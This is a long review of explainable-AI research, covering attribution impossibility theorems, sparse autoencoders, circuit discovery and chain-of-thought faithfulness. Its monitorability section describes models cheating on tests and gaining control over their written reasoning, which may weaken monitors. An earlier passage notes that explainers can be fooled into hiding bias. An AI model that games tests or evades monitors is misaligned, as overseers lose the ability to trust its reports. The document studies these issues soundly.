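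The method increases agreement. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the share of feature pairs that the two explainers put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on new data. The share also rose for explainers not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

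Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that the penalty pushes the network towards a linear function, since a constant slope is an easy way to make the gradient at a point match the average gradient along a path. If so, the explainers agree more because the network has become simpler. Greater agreement could be worth a small loss of accuracy, but the penalty doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use. They acknowledge that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. They see it as a sanity check that makes the choice of explainer matter less and may justify more trust in the explanations.

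Agreement between explainers justifies more trust when they could easily have disagreed. The gradient and SmoothGrad fit similar functions in similar neighbourhoods, so their agreement is weak evidence. Even explainers with less in common can agree on something misleading. For the model X1 + X2 discussed earlier, most explainers mark the pure noise X2 as important, so a scientist who took a majority vote would conclude that X2 is related to the target.

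Agreement between explainers may also reveal very little about a complex model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that several common explanations, including gradients and SHAP scores, don't narrow down a model's possible predictions on other inputs unless one already knows the model is fairly simple. Explainers could therefore agree about one applicant without showing how the model treats nearly everyone else.

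A developer can also make explainers agree on purpose. LIME and SHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, many of which look nothing like real people. Hinns and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on the artificial inputs. Both explainers then make the model look unbiased, so an auditor who compared them would find no disagreement to investigate.

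## What can be proved once a task is defined

Someone refused a loan may want to know whether earning a little more would raise their score. Anyone who can run the model can work out the answer, so researchers can prove how well an explanation answers this question without first agreeing on what interpretability is. They have proved several theorems of this kind, most of them negative.

### Inferring the effect of a small change

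Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study explainers with two properties that people often cite as reasons to trust them. An explainer is complete if its scores account for the whole difference between the model's output and a baseline:

sum of scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The plain gradient is not complete.

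The task is to infer from the scores how the model responds when one feature changes by up to a certain amount and the others stay fixed. The applicant has an income of £30,000, and the baseline income is £40,000. In the loan formula, income contributes 0.01 per £1,000. The table compares this formula with two other models that differ only in what income contributes. Between the values shown, the contribution changes linearly.

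| Income | Loan formula | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| £35,000 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| £40,000 (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The explainer is linear, so income's score depends only on the model's own column. It is also complete, so that score must be the applicant's value minus the baseline value, which is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 for all three models. Debt and late payments also get the same scores across the models. Yet earning £5,000 more would raise the applicant's output in the loan formula, lower it in the second model and leave it unchanged in the third. Conversely, the explainer can give income very different scores for two models that are identical between £25,000 and £35,000, because they differ at £40,000.

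Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the user has a rule for turning the attribution scores into a verdict, either "more income lowers the model's score" or "more income raises it". Sensitivity, also called recall, is the probability that the verdict is "lowers" when more income does lower the model's score. Specificity is the probability that the verdict is "raises" when more income does raise the score. The user doesn't know which model the lender has, so each probability is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

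Let q be the probability that the rule returns "lowers" for the scores that the three models share. Its sensitivity is then at most q, because of the second model, and its specificity is at most 1 − q, because of the loan formula. So

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the model also totals 1, with 0.5 for each. A more sophisticated rule won't help, since it uses the same scores.

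The theorem extends this argument to every complete and linear explainer, every input and every pair of behaviours near that input. It has two main conditions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is usually true of a black picture or a set of past applicants. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain pairs like the ones in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods do reveal how a linear model behaves.

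If the change to a feature is small enough, the gradient reliably shows whether the model responds to it, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still be no better than guessing. In the table, the slopes at £30,000 are +0.01, −0.01 and 0 per £1,000, so they distinguish all three models. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too. It gave the applicant's late payments a score of zero, although having no late payments would have got them the loan.

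People do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unsafe. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. The theorem is about features with many possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, but the inference is unsafe there too. If two criteria each change the result by the same amount when used alone but cancel out when used together, both have a Shapley value of exactly zero.

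### Typical models and direct queries

A lender's model probably doesn't look like the second model in the table. The theorem shows only that such models exist, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at how often the scores mislead.

They first analysed simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope. For example, with n = 2 and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75, the slope is positive if a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only if a is above 4. The score therefore has the wrong sign for about 31% of the curves.

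They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three collections of small images. The tables covered wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and the ages of abalone. For 20 test examples per dataset, they used each explainer's scores to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The second question matters if someone wants to know whether a model is using a watermark on an X-ray.

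SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so that the slope at one point was a better guide to how the network behaved nearby.

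These results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived models. The image results matter less to most users, though, because the experiments treated each pixel as a feature, and few people need to know how a single pixel affects a model's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues found the right answers by varying one feature across 20 copies of an example, within 10% of the feature's range in either direction, and running the network on each copy. For an example with ten features, answering the question about increasing or decreasing a feature takes 200 runs this way. Their version of SHAP for tables used up to 500 subsets of features and 100 background cases, which can require 50,000 runs. Someone with access to the model could have got a better answer with less computation by running these tests instead of the explainer.

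Once the question is this specific, its answer can have the same kind of guarantee as accuracy. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the model's average output is higher for incomes up to £5,000 above the applicant's than for incomes up to £5,000 below. These averages are much like risk, with a range of incomes as the population. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the lender can run the model on 1,000 random incomes from each range and apply Hoeffding's inequality. Each measured average is then within 0.043 of the true one with 95% confidence, however the model works internally. With 100,000 incomes, which still takes little computation, the margin is 0.0043.

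Other questions need an assumption about the model. If the lender asks whether any raise of up to £10,000 would change the score, a few queries could miss a model that reacts only to incomes between £33,000 and £33,001. But if the lender knows that the score never changes by more than 0.02 per £1,000, income must rise by at least £2,500 for the score to change by 0.05, and by another £2,500 for it to return. Checking raises of £2,500, £5,000, £7,500 and £10,000 is then enough to detect any change of 0.05 or more.

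Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result using random queries. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and already knows a limit on how fast the output can change. About 20,000 queries detect such a response over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method isn't practical for a whole image. The proof against SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds for models that obey the same limit.

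### What an explanation rules out

The applicant usually can't query the lender's model. They have one decision and perhaps one explanation, and they may have no precise question in mind. Günther and colleagues therefore set a lower standard, requiring that the recipient learn something from the explanation about the model's other predictions.

They start with a class of models, F, that represents what the recipient already knows. For example, F might contain all decision trees with at most three levels. The recipient then learns the prediction for one input, x₀, which rules out some models, and the explanation may rule out more:

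- **F_predict** contains the models in F that make the same prediction for x₀.
- **F_explain** contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation would also be valid.

The explanation is informative if, when we draw some other inputs at random, there is a probability above zero that the models in F_explain can't produce every combination of predictions for those inputs that the models in F_predict can. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but never informative.

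Suppose the applicant knows that the score is a straight-line function of income and that it is 0.35 at £30,000. The score at £40,000 could still be almost anything. The gradient is informative because it removes this uncertainty. If the lender adds that the gradient is 0.01 per £1,000, only one line fits, and the score at £40,000 must be 0.45.

Suppose instead that the applicant knows only that the score stays within 0.001 of some straight line. That line might fall by 0.01 per £1,000, which would put the score at £40,000 near 0.25. The model could still have a slope of +0.01 per £1,000 at exactly £30,000 because of a small bump, about £10 wide, in which the score rises by 0.0001. For any finite list of other applicants whose incomes differ from £30,000, the bump can be narrow enough to miss them all. The gradient therefore rules out nothing about how the model treats these people, even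 though the model's graph would look almost the same as a straight line.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four common kinds of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is a rule that covers the input, such as "income below £35,000 and at least two late payments", together with the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be any | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
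|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | decision tree, however deep | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | decision tree, however deep | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | a tree of limited depth |

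The result for SHAP also covers additive models whose curves are decision trees of any depth, even though SHAP recovers the contributions in an additive model exactly. A score of −0.10 for income means that the income curve is 0.10 below its average at the applicant's own income. But if the curve can jump anywhere, its height there doesn't limit its height at £31,000.

Two kinds of explanation remain informative even for the unrestricted classes in the table. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the decision for everyone the rule covers. If a counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, every closer input gets the same decision as the applicant. But most software searches for a reasonably close counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

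More explanations of the same kind don't help. If one SHAP explanation is uninformative for arbitrarily deep trees, a million of them are too, because a deep enough tree can match each one by adjusting its predictions on a tiny part of the input space. The negative results also assume an honest provider who computes every explanation exactly.

The positive results are weaker than the word "informative" may suggest. Suppose the applicant knows that the model is a tree with four endpoints. Before any explanation, the tree could give the applicant and three other people four different scores, all of them refusals. Once the lender describes one changed application that it would approve, at least one endpoint must lead to approval, so the four people can't all receive different scores and all be refused. The explanation counts as informative because it rules out that possibility, but it may not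 help the applicant much.

An explanation can be more useful if it gives the recipient a numerical limit on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose an applicant earning £30,000 has a score of 0.35, and the slope for income at that point is 0.01 per £1,000. If the lender guarantees that the slope changes by no more than 0.001 for each additional £1,000, the score at £32,000 must be between 0.368 and 0.372. At £50,000, the score could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.75, so the applicant can't tell whether that income would be enough.

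Günther and colleagues conjecture more generally that local explanations can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. This does not necessarily favour interpretable models, because "simple" can mean that the output changes slowly. A neural network with a proven limit on how fast its slope changes would count as simple, even though nobody could read it.

### Ranking features when models are retrained

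Both sets of theorems concern explanations of one trained model. But people often use feature rankings to make broader claims, for example that income matters more than savings for predicting repayment. A lender that retrains its model every month presumably hopes such a ranking stays the same unless the data change.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this hope can conflict with two others. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance and define three properties:

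- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it ranks one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

The theorem applies when training can produce models that put two features in opposite orders. To prove it, suppose one training run gives income an importance of 0.12 and savings 0.08, and another run reverses these scores. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. Whichever feature comes first, the ranking contradicts one model's scores, so it isn't faithful.

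Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The core theorem assumes only that the two opposite models exist. The proof is so short, however, that few people would have doubted its logic without this check. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often training produces opposite orders.

Strong correlation makes this more likely, because a model can rely on either of two features that carry nearly the same information. If the features are also interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should come first in half of the models. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models trained with different random seeds, their order had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if each feature came first half the time.

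But correlation alone isn't enough to reverse the order of two features. In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.95, the order flipped about half the time when the features had equal effects and never when their effects were unequal. According to the paper's subtitle, no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity", meaning strong correlation. That claim is too broad unless training can also reverse the order.

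Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had a different order in three or more of the 20 models than in the rest. The share was 93% among datasets with at least 20 features. This shows that the problem is common, but not that most rankings are mostly wrong. One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count, and a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs.

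One way out is to give up on ranking every pair. Caraker and colleagues average the importance scores of many separately trained models and report a tie when two features are too close to separate. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. To get the order of a pair right about 95% of the time, they estimate that one needs

number of models ≥ 2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

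where Δ is the difference between the two features' average scores and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the two measures of cell nuclei, Δ is only about 0.15 of σ, so the estimate is about 120 models. For features with exactly equal importance, no number is enough, and a tie is the right answer.

A lender can still explain a particular refusal. The applicant wants to know about the model that refused them, and its ranking doesn't change unless someone retrains it or changes the explainer. The average over 25 models could mislead the applicant if the lender's model relies mainly on income and most of the others rely on savings. The theorem is more of a problem for scientists who use one trained model to decide which variables are the best predictors of a disease.

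### Restoring guarantees

The negative theorems are easy to overstate. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a user can't rely on SHAP for certain questions without knowing more about the model, but SHAP may still give the right answer for many models that people actually train. Günther and colleagues count a model as ruled out only if it is logically inconsistent with the explanation. The model with a £10 bump at exactly the applicant's income is consistent with the slope, so it isn't ruled out, even though a sensible person would consider it very unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probabilities to future work, and their results cover only tabular data. They also say that uninformative explanations can be useful for finding bugs or exploring data, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm.

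However, it is hard to say how unlikely such models are, because nobody has a well-defined distribution of the models that training produces. The claim that "SHAP usually works" is therefore vague until someone specifies the models and the question. The theorems are strongest against a lender or software company that promises reliable explanations for any model. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise concludes that attribution scores have no meaning apart from the assumptions used to define them.

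Sometimes a small change in procedure is enough to get a guarantee. Researchers often average a feature's absolute SHAP scores over a whole dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that the model can still depend on a feature whose average is exactly zero. In the paper's example, all the data lie on a ring and the model's output clearly depends on both coordinates, but the first coordinate has a SHAP score of zero at every point on the ring.

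This is possible because the marginal version of SHAP also runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, here points off the ring. The model's outputs at those points can cancel out the effect of the first coordinate. The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the average includes these combinations. A small average then does justify dropping the feature. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if the average absolute score is at most ε, some function that doesn't use the feature satisfies

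average squared difference from the model < d² × ε

where the average is over the shuffled data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP, the approximation that most people use, with an additional term for sampling error.

With three features and an average score of 0.001, the squared difference is below 0.009, so the two functions typically differ by less than 0.1. With 30 features and the same average score, the bound is 0.9, which is useless because even a function that always returns 0.5 has a squared difference of at most 0.25. A researcher with 30 features would need a much smaller average score to use the theorem to judge whether the feature was safe to drop.

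Other researchers try to certify individual explanations, for instance by proving that an explanation, or the ranking of its scores, is robust to adding or removing features. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes this literature as still emerging. Such a certificate covers one stated property, so users still have to decide whether that property matters for their question.

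## Whether methods for language models escape the problem

Those theorems are about explainers that work on a model's inputs and outputs, while much research on language models studies the network's internals. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify, 18% were about feature attribution, 19% about mechanistic interpretability and 31% about concept-based explanations.

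Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineer trained networks to find features and circuits. The lender's features were inputs such as income, but here a feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that seems to stand for something, such as baseball. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a computation, such as working out which of two people a sentence should mention next.

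A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions (weighted combinations of these numbers) and hope that each one has a single meaning.

### Extracting features

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that someone trains on the activity of a larger one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as two steps. If x is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, then

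z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The first step turns x into a much longer list z, and σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. The second step tries to rebuild x from z. Each entry of z belongs to one feature, and the matching row of W₂ is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

so the autoencoder has to rebuild x from only a few features. The main autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used have about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 are active at a time.

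The user must choose λ. Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild x from 10 features with a squared error of 4, or from 40 features with a squared error of 1. The totals are 4 + 10λ and 1 + 40λ, so training favours 10 features if λ is above 0.1 and 40 if it is below. The user also chooses the layer and the length of z. A longer z may have separate features for baseball and cricket where a shorter one has a single feature for sport.

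The user could decide which of these is right if "concept" had a definition, but it doesn't. The user can't decide by reconstruction error either, because a longer z usually lowers it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) calls the evaluation of sparse autoencoders an open problem because there is no true set of features to compare them with. Even with fixed settings, the result may not be unique. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

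### Testing features on detection and steering

Researchers can still test whether the features are useful. Wu and colleagues did this with two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have about two and nine billion parameters. They looked at two layers of each model and sampled 500 concepts per layer from a public list of feature labels. Language models had written these labels from the texts that activated each feature.

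In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The score was the probability that a text with the concept ranked above one without it, so guessing would get 0.5. In the steering task, the method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. With a sparse autoencoder, this means shifting the model's activity along the feature's direction. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these grades, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

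| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a few added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

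Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activity on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the direction. It beat the sparse autoencoders on both tasks.

The last two rows make the detection results harder to interpret. When Wu and colleagues used example texts to pick the feature that best detected a concept, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoders often had a feature that tracked the concept, but the label was on a different one. But a classifier that used only word counts, with no information from inside the model, did about as well. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a direction plays any role in the model's computation.

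Steering is a better test because it changes the model's activity and shows the effect. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering would confirm a feature's true label. They thought bad labels had put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, so they made new labels from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept only the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, but worse than prompting.

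This is a fair reply to the claim that sparse autoencoders can't steer, but the comparison favors them. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the list, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that matched a tag well. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, so the new labels explain only part of the improvement. The experiment also didn't settle how sparse an autoencoder should be. Earlier work found a closer link between interpretable features and good steering in sparser autoencoders, but sparsity made little difference here.

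Steering can also work with a feature whose label is wrong. It often requires values far above normal, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as controlled damage to the model. A feature that makes a model write about baseball when someone forces it to an extreme value may stand for something broader in ordinary use, such as American sport.

### One circuit or many

In a standard exercise in circuit research, a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers want to know which parts of the network produce this answer.

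Their main technique is activation patching. They run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one that no longer points to Mary, and store its internal activity each time. Then they repeat one of the runs with a single component's activity replaced by its activity from the other run. If putting the altered activity into the original run ruins the answer, the component was necessary. If putting the original activity into the altered run restores the answer, it was sufficient. Automated methods repeat these tests, or estimate their results, for every connection, and the connections that matter most make up the circuit. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 32,491 connections in the usual way of counting.

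Even a small network can have many circuits for the same task, though people often speak of "the" circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, which makes over 45,000 explanations in total.

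One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count activity above 0.3 as "on", but "A and B" if we count only activity above 0.7. Both interpretations fit the same activity, and nothing in the network determines which threshold to use.

Méloux and colleagues also started with a candidate algorithm and then looked for a place in the network that responds to interventions as the algorithm predicts. Two algorithms for XOR passed this test perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 ways. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, at least up to four tasks, so one might hope that language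 models, which do many tasks, have fewer competing explanations.

Results on GPT-2 don't support that hope. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit for the Mary-and-John task and then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both circuits got every sentence right with everything else in the network set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, which is 4.1% of all the connections in either.

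The penalty was meant to make the circuits differ, but they also differed without it. In 20 searches that varied only in their random starting point, 0.3% of the connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. This percentage would fall with more searches even if each pair of circuits overlapped considerably, so the 4.1% is more informative.

Chen and colleagues also found three connections that solve 86.7% of the sentences on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Someone who tested connections one at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered.

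Different circuits might still represent the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the text, and they varied only how common the tokens were. The 75 resulting circuits differed, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core that most conditions shared reached at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small networks to follow two rules that used different components, and their tests detected that difference. The tests were therefore probably sensitive enough to find a difference in mechanism in the copying task if there had been one.

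Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a preregistered analysis of GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. In 7,561 of them the method returned a circuit, which a fixed rule turned into a statement such as "early layers, spread over many components". Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Functional agreement between these circuits was barely above chance, so they weren't interchangeable either.

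Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the settings included both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which test different claims about an explanation, as with the words in the film review. But when Mahale compared only circuits chosen by the same measure, the statements still differed 59.4% of the time. When he compared only circuits of the same size, and looked only at which layers they pointed to, the figure fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method therefore finds something real, but two competent analysts could easily report different findings.

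These two studies are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and Mahale changed the method. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task. A model may also process variants of the same task differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another, such as one with three people instead of two. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that even replacing examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit, and offers stability guarantees as a remedy.

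Stability alone wouldn't be enough. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are fairly consistent across examples of a task, but removing them damages other tasks just as much. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next. The paper raises the question of whether researchers should redefine a circuit as something fuzzy that varies with the input.

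Whether this matters depends on what someone wants from a circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour may likewise be happy with any circuit that works. Chen and colleagues still consider circuits meaningful and causally relevant, provided no one presents a single circuit as the only mechanism. But these methods can't tell an auditor which route a model took to its decision.

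### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is appealing as an explanation because it is in plain language and comes from the model itself. Researchers usually call it faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning, but they test this in incompatible ways.

Suppose a model answers A to a chemistry question. Someone adds the remark "my professor thinks it's B", and the model now writes a chemical argument for B and answers B, without mentioning the professor. If someone then deletes the argument and makes the model answer at once, it goes back to A. The argument is unfaithful if faithfulness means mentioning whatever changed the answer, but faithful if it means that the answer depends on the argument.

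The definitions can also disagree when the text leaves out nothing important but the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, a model that works out 7 + 5 in writing would probably answer 12 without the working. Another definition could require the written steps to match the steps inside the network, but someone would then have to identify those steps, and one tiny XOR network had over 45,000 candidate descriptions.

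*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from several other properties, including whether the chain of thought agrees with the final answer. The paper measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A text could do well on both without accurately describing how the model got its answer.

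Researchers at OpenAI have moved to the narrower question of how well a reader, or monitor, can tell something specific about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed to measure this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, repeats their definition of monitorability as "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions".

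Guan and colleagues use three types of test:

- **Intervention tests** change the input, for example by adding the professor's opinion, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect on the model.
- **Process tests** use problems with known routes to the solution and ask which one the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

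The g-mean² metric is based on the product of sensitivity and specificity. If a monitor catches 80% of the programs that cheat and clears 90% of those that don't, the product is 0.72. A monitor that flags every program has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, so the product is 0 and the metric avoids the accuracy paradox.

Like simulation tests with people, monitorability evaluations have right answers and a scoring rule. Their scores also depend on the reader. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests its models with three fixed monitors on twelve tasks, so anyone can see whose understanding the scores refer to. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the metric in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, which lets outsiders check results much as they can with accuracy.

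Monitorability, however, does not measure whether the text is a true explanation. If a model tends to write "let's keep this simple" before it cheats, a monitor can use the phrase to predict cheating, even though the phrase does not explain the cheating. Someone also has to choose the properties and the tasks, and a high score for detecting cheating on tests does not guarantee that a monitor will detect other kinds of behaviour.

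Even with this definition, researchers sometimes use proxy measures. In a November 2026 study of how training affects monitorability, Wang and colleagues use two proxies, which are how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, and acknowledges that both proxies are imperfect.

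### Claims that an experiment can refute

The best defence of this research is that tests can show its claims to be false. If a direction stands for baseball, amplifying it should produce text about baseball, but in *AxBench* such predictions often failed. A circuit said to be enough for a task should work alone, including on new variants of the task, and it often doesn't. Lipton's complaint that claims about interpretability were quasi-scientific applies less to these claims than to a saliency map judged only by whether it looks sensible.

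The defence is weaker for the larger claims that people base on such results. An intervention can refute a proposed circuit, but a circuit that passes the test may not be the only one, as the two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 show. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the reasons for leaving parts out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra neuron doesn't make a rival explanation obviously wrong.

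Some of this research also aims to understand how models work rather than to explain their decisions to users. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism mainly at methods that promise to help users, and exempt work on model internals that seeks a scientific understanding of deep learning. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, though very critical of the field, also separates explaining decisions to users from finding out how a model works, and argues for keeping the latter as technical analysis. A biologist can study a cell without making it understandable to patients, so it seems reasonable not to require user studies from researchers who study a network's internals.

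The exemption applies only while the results are used only for research. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale chose his statements to fit that requirement. If a company filed a circuit as this documentation, regulators would have to rely on it, even though another analyst with the same model and equally defensible settings might have filed the opposite account.

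## How serious the criticism is, and the replies to it

Critics of explainable AI agree that interpretability has no precise definition, but they draw different conclusions. Some say that researchers make claims nobody can refute, so their results don't form a body of knowledge. Others say that nobody needs interpretability, or that the field is asking the wrong question. Some also worry that legislators have already written the undefined notion into law. These criticisms partly undermine one another. For example, if nobody needs interpretability, being unable to measure it hardly matters.

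### Claims that nobody can refute

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is wrong. "This classifier will be right about 85% of next year's borrowers" is falsifiable, because the lender can wait and count. The claim "Our method makes models more interpretable" is not falsifiable unless the method's inventors say what would count as failure. The complaint that such claims are quasi-scientific dates from 2016. Ten years later, in a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at how researchers work.

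They collected 617 recent papers on explainable AI and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability, and 11% included a user study. About a fifth emphasised theory, usually about side issues.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 22, or 88%. If the model was wrong about 12% of the papers on every question, the true share with a formal definition could be anywhere from zero to 23%, and the share proposing new methods anywhere from 65% to 89%. So it is safe to conclude that papers proposing new methods far outnumber those with a formal definition, but the 11% figure for formal definitions is only rough.

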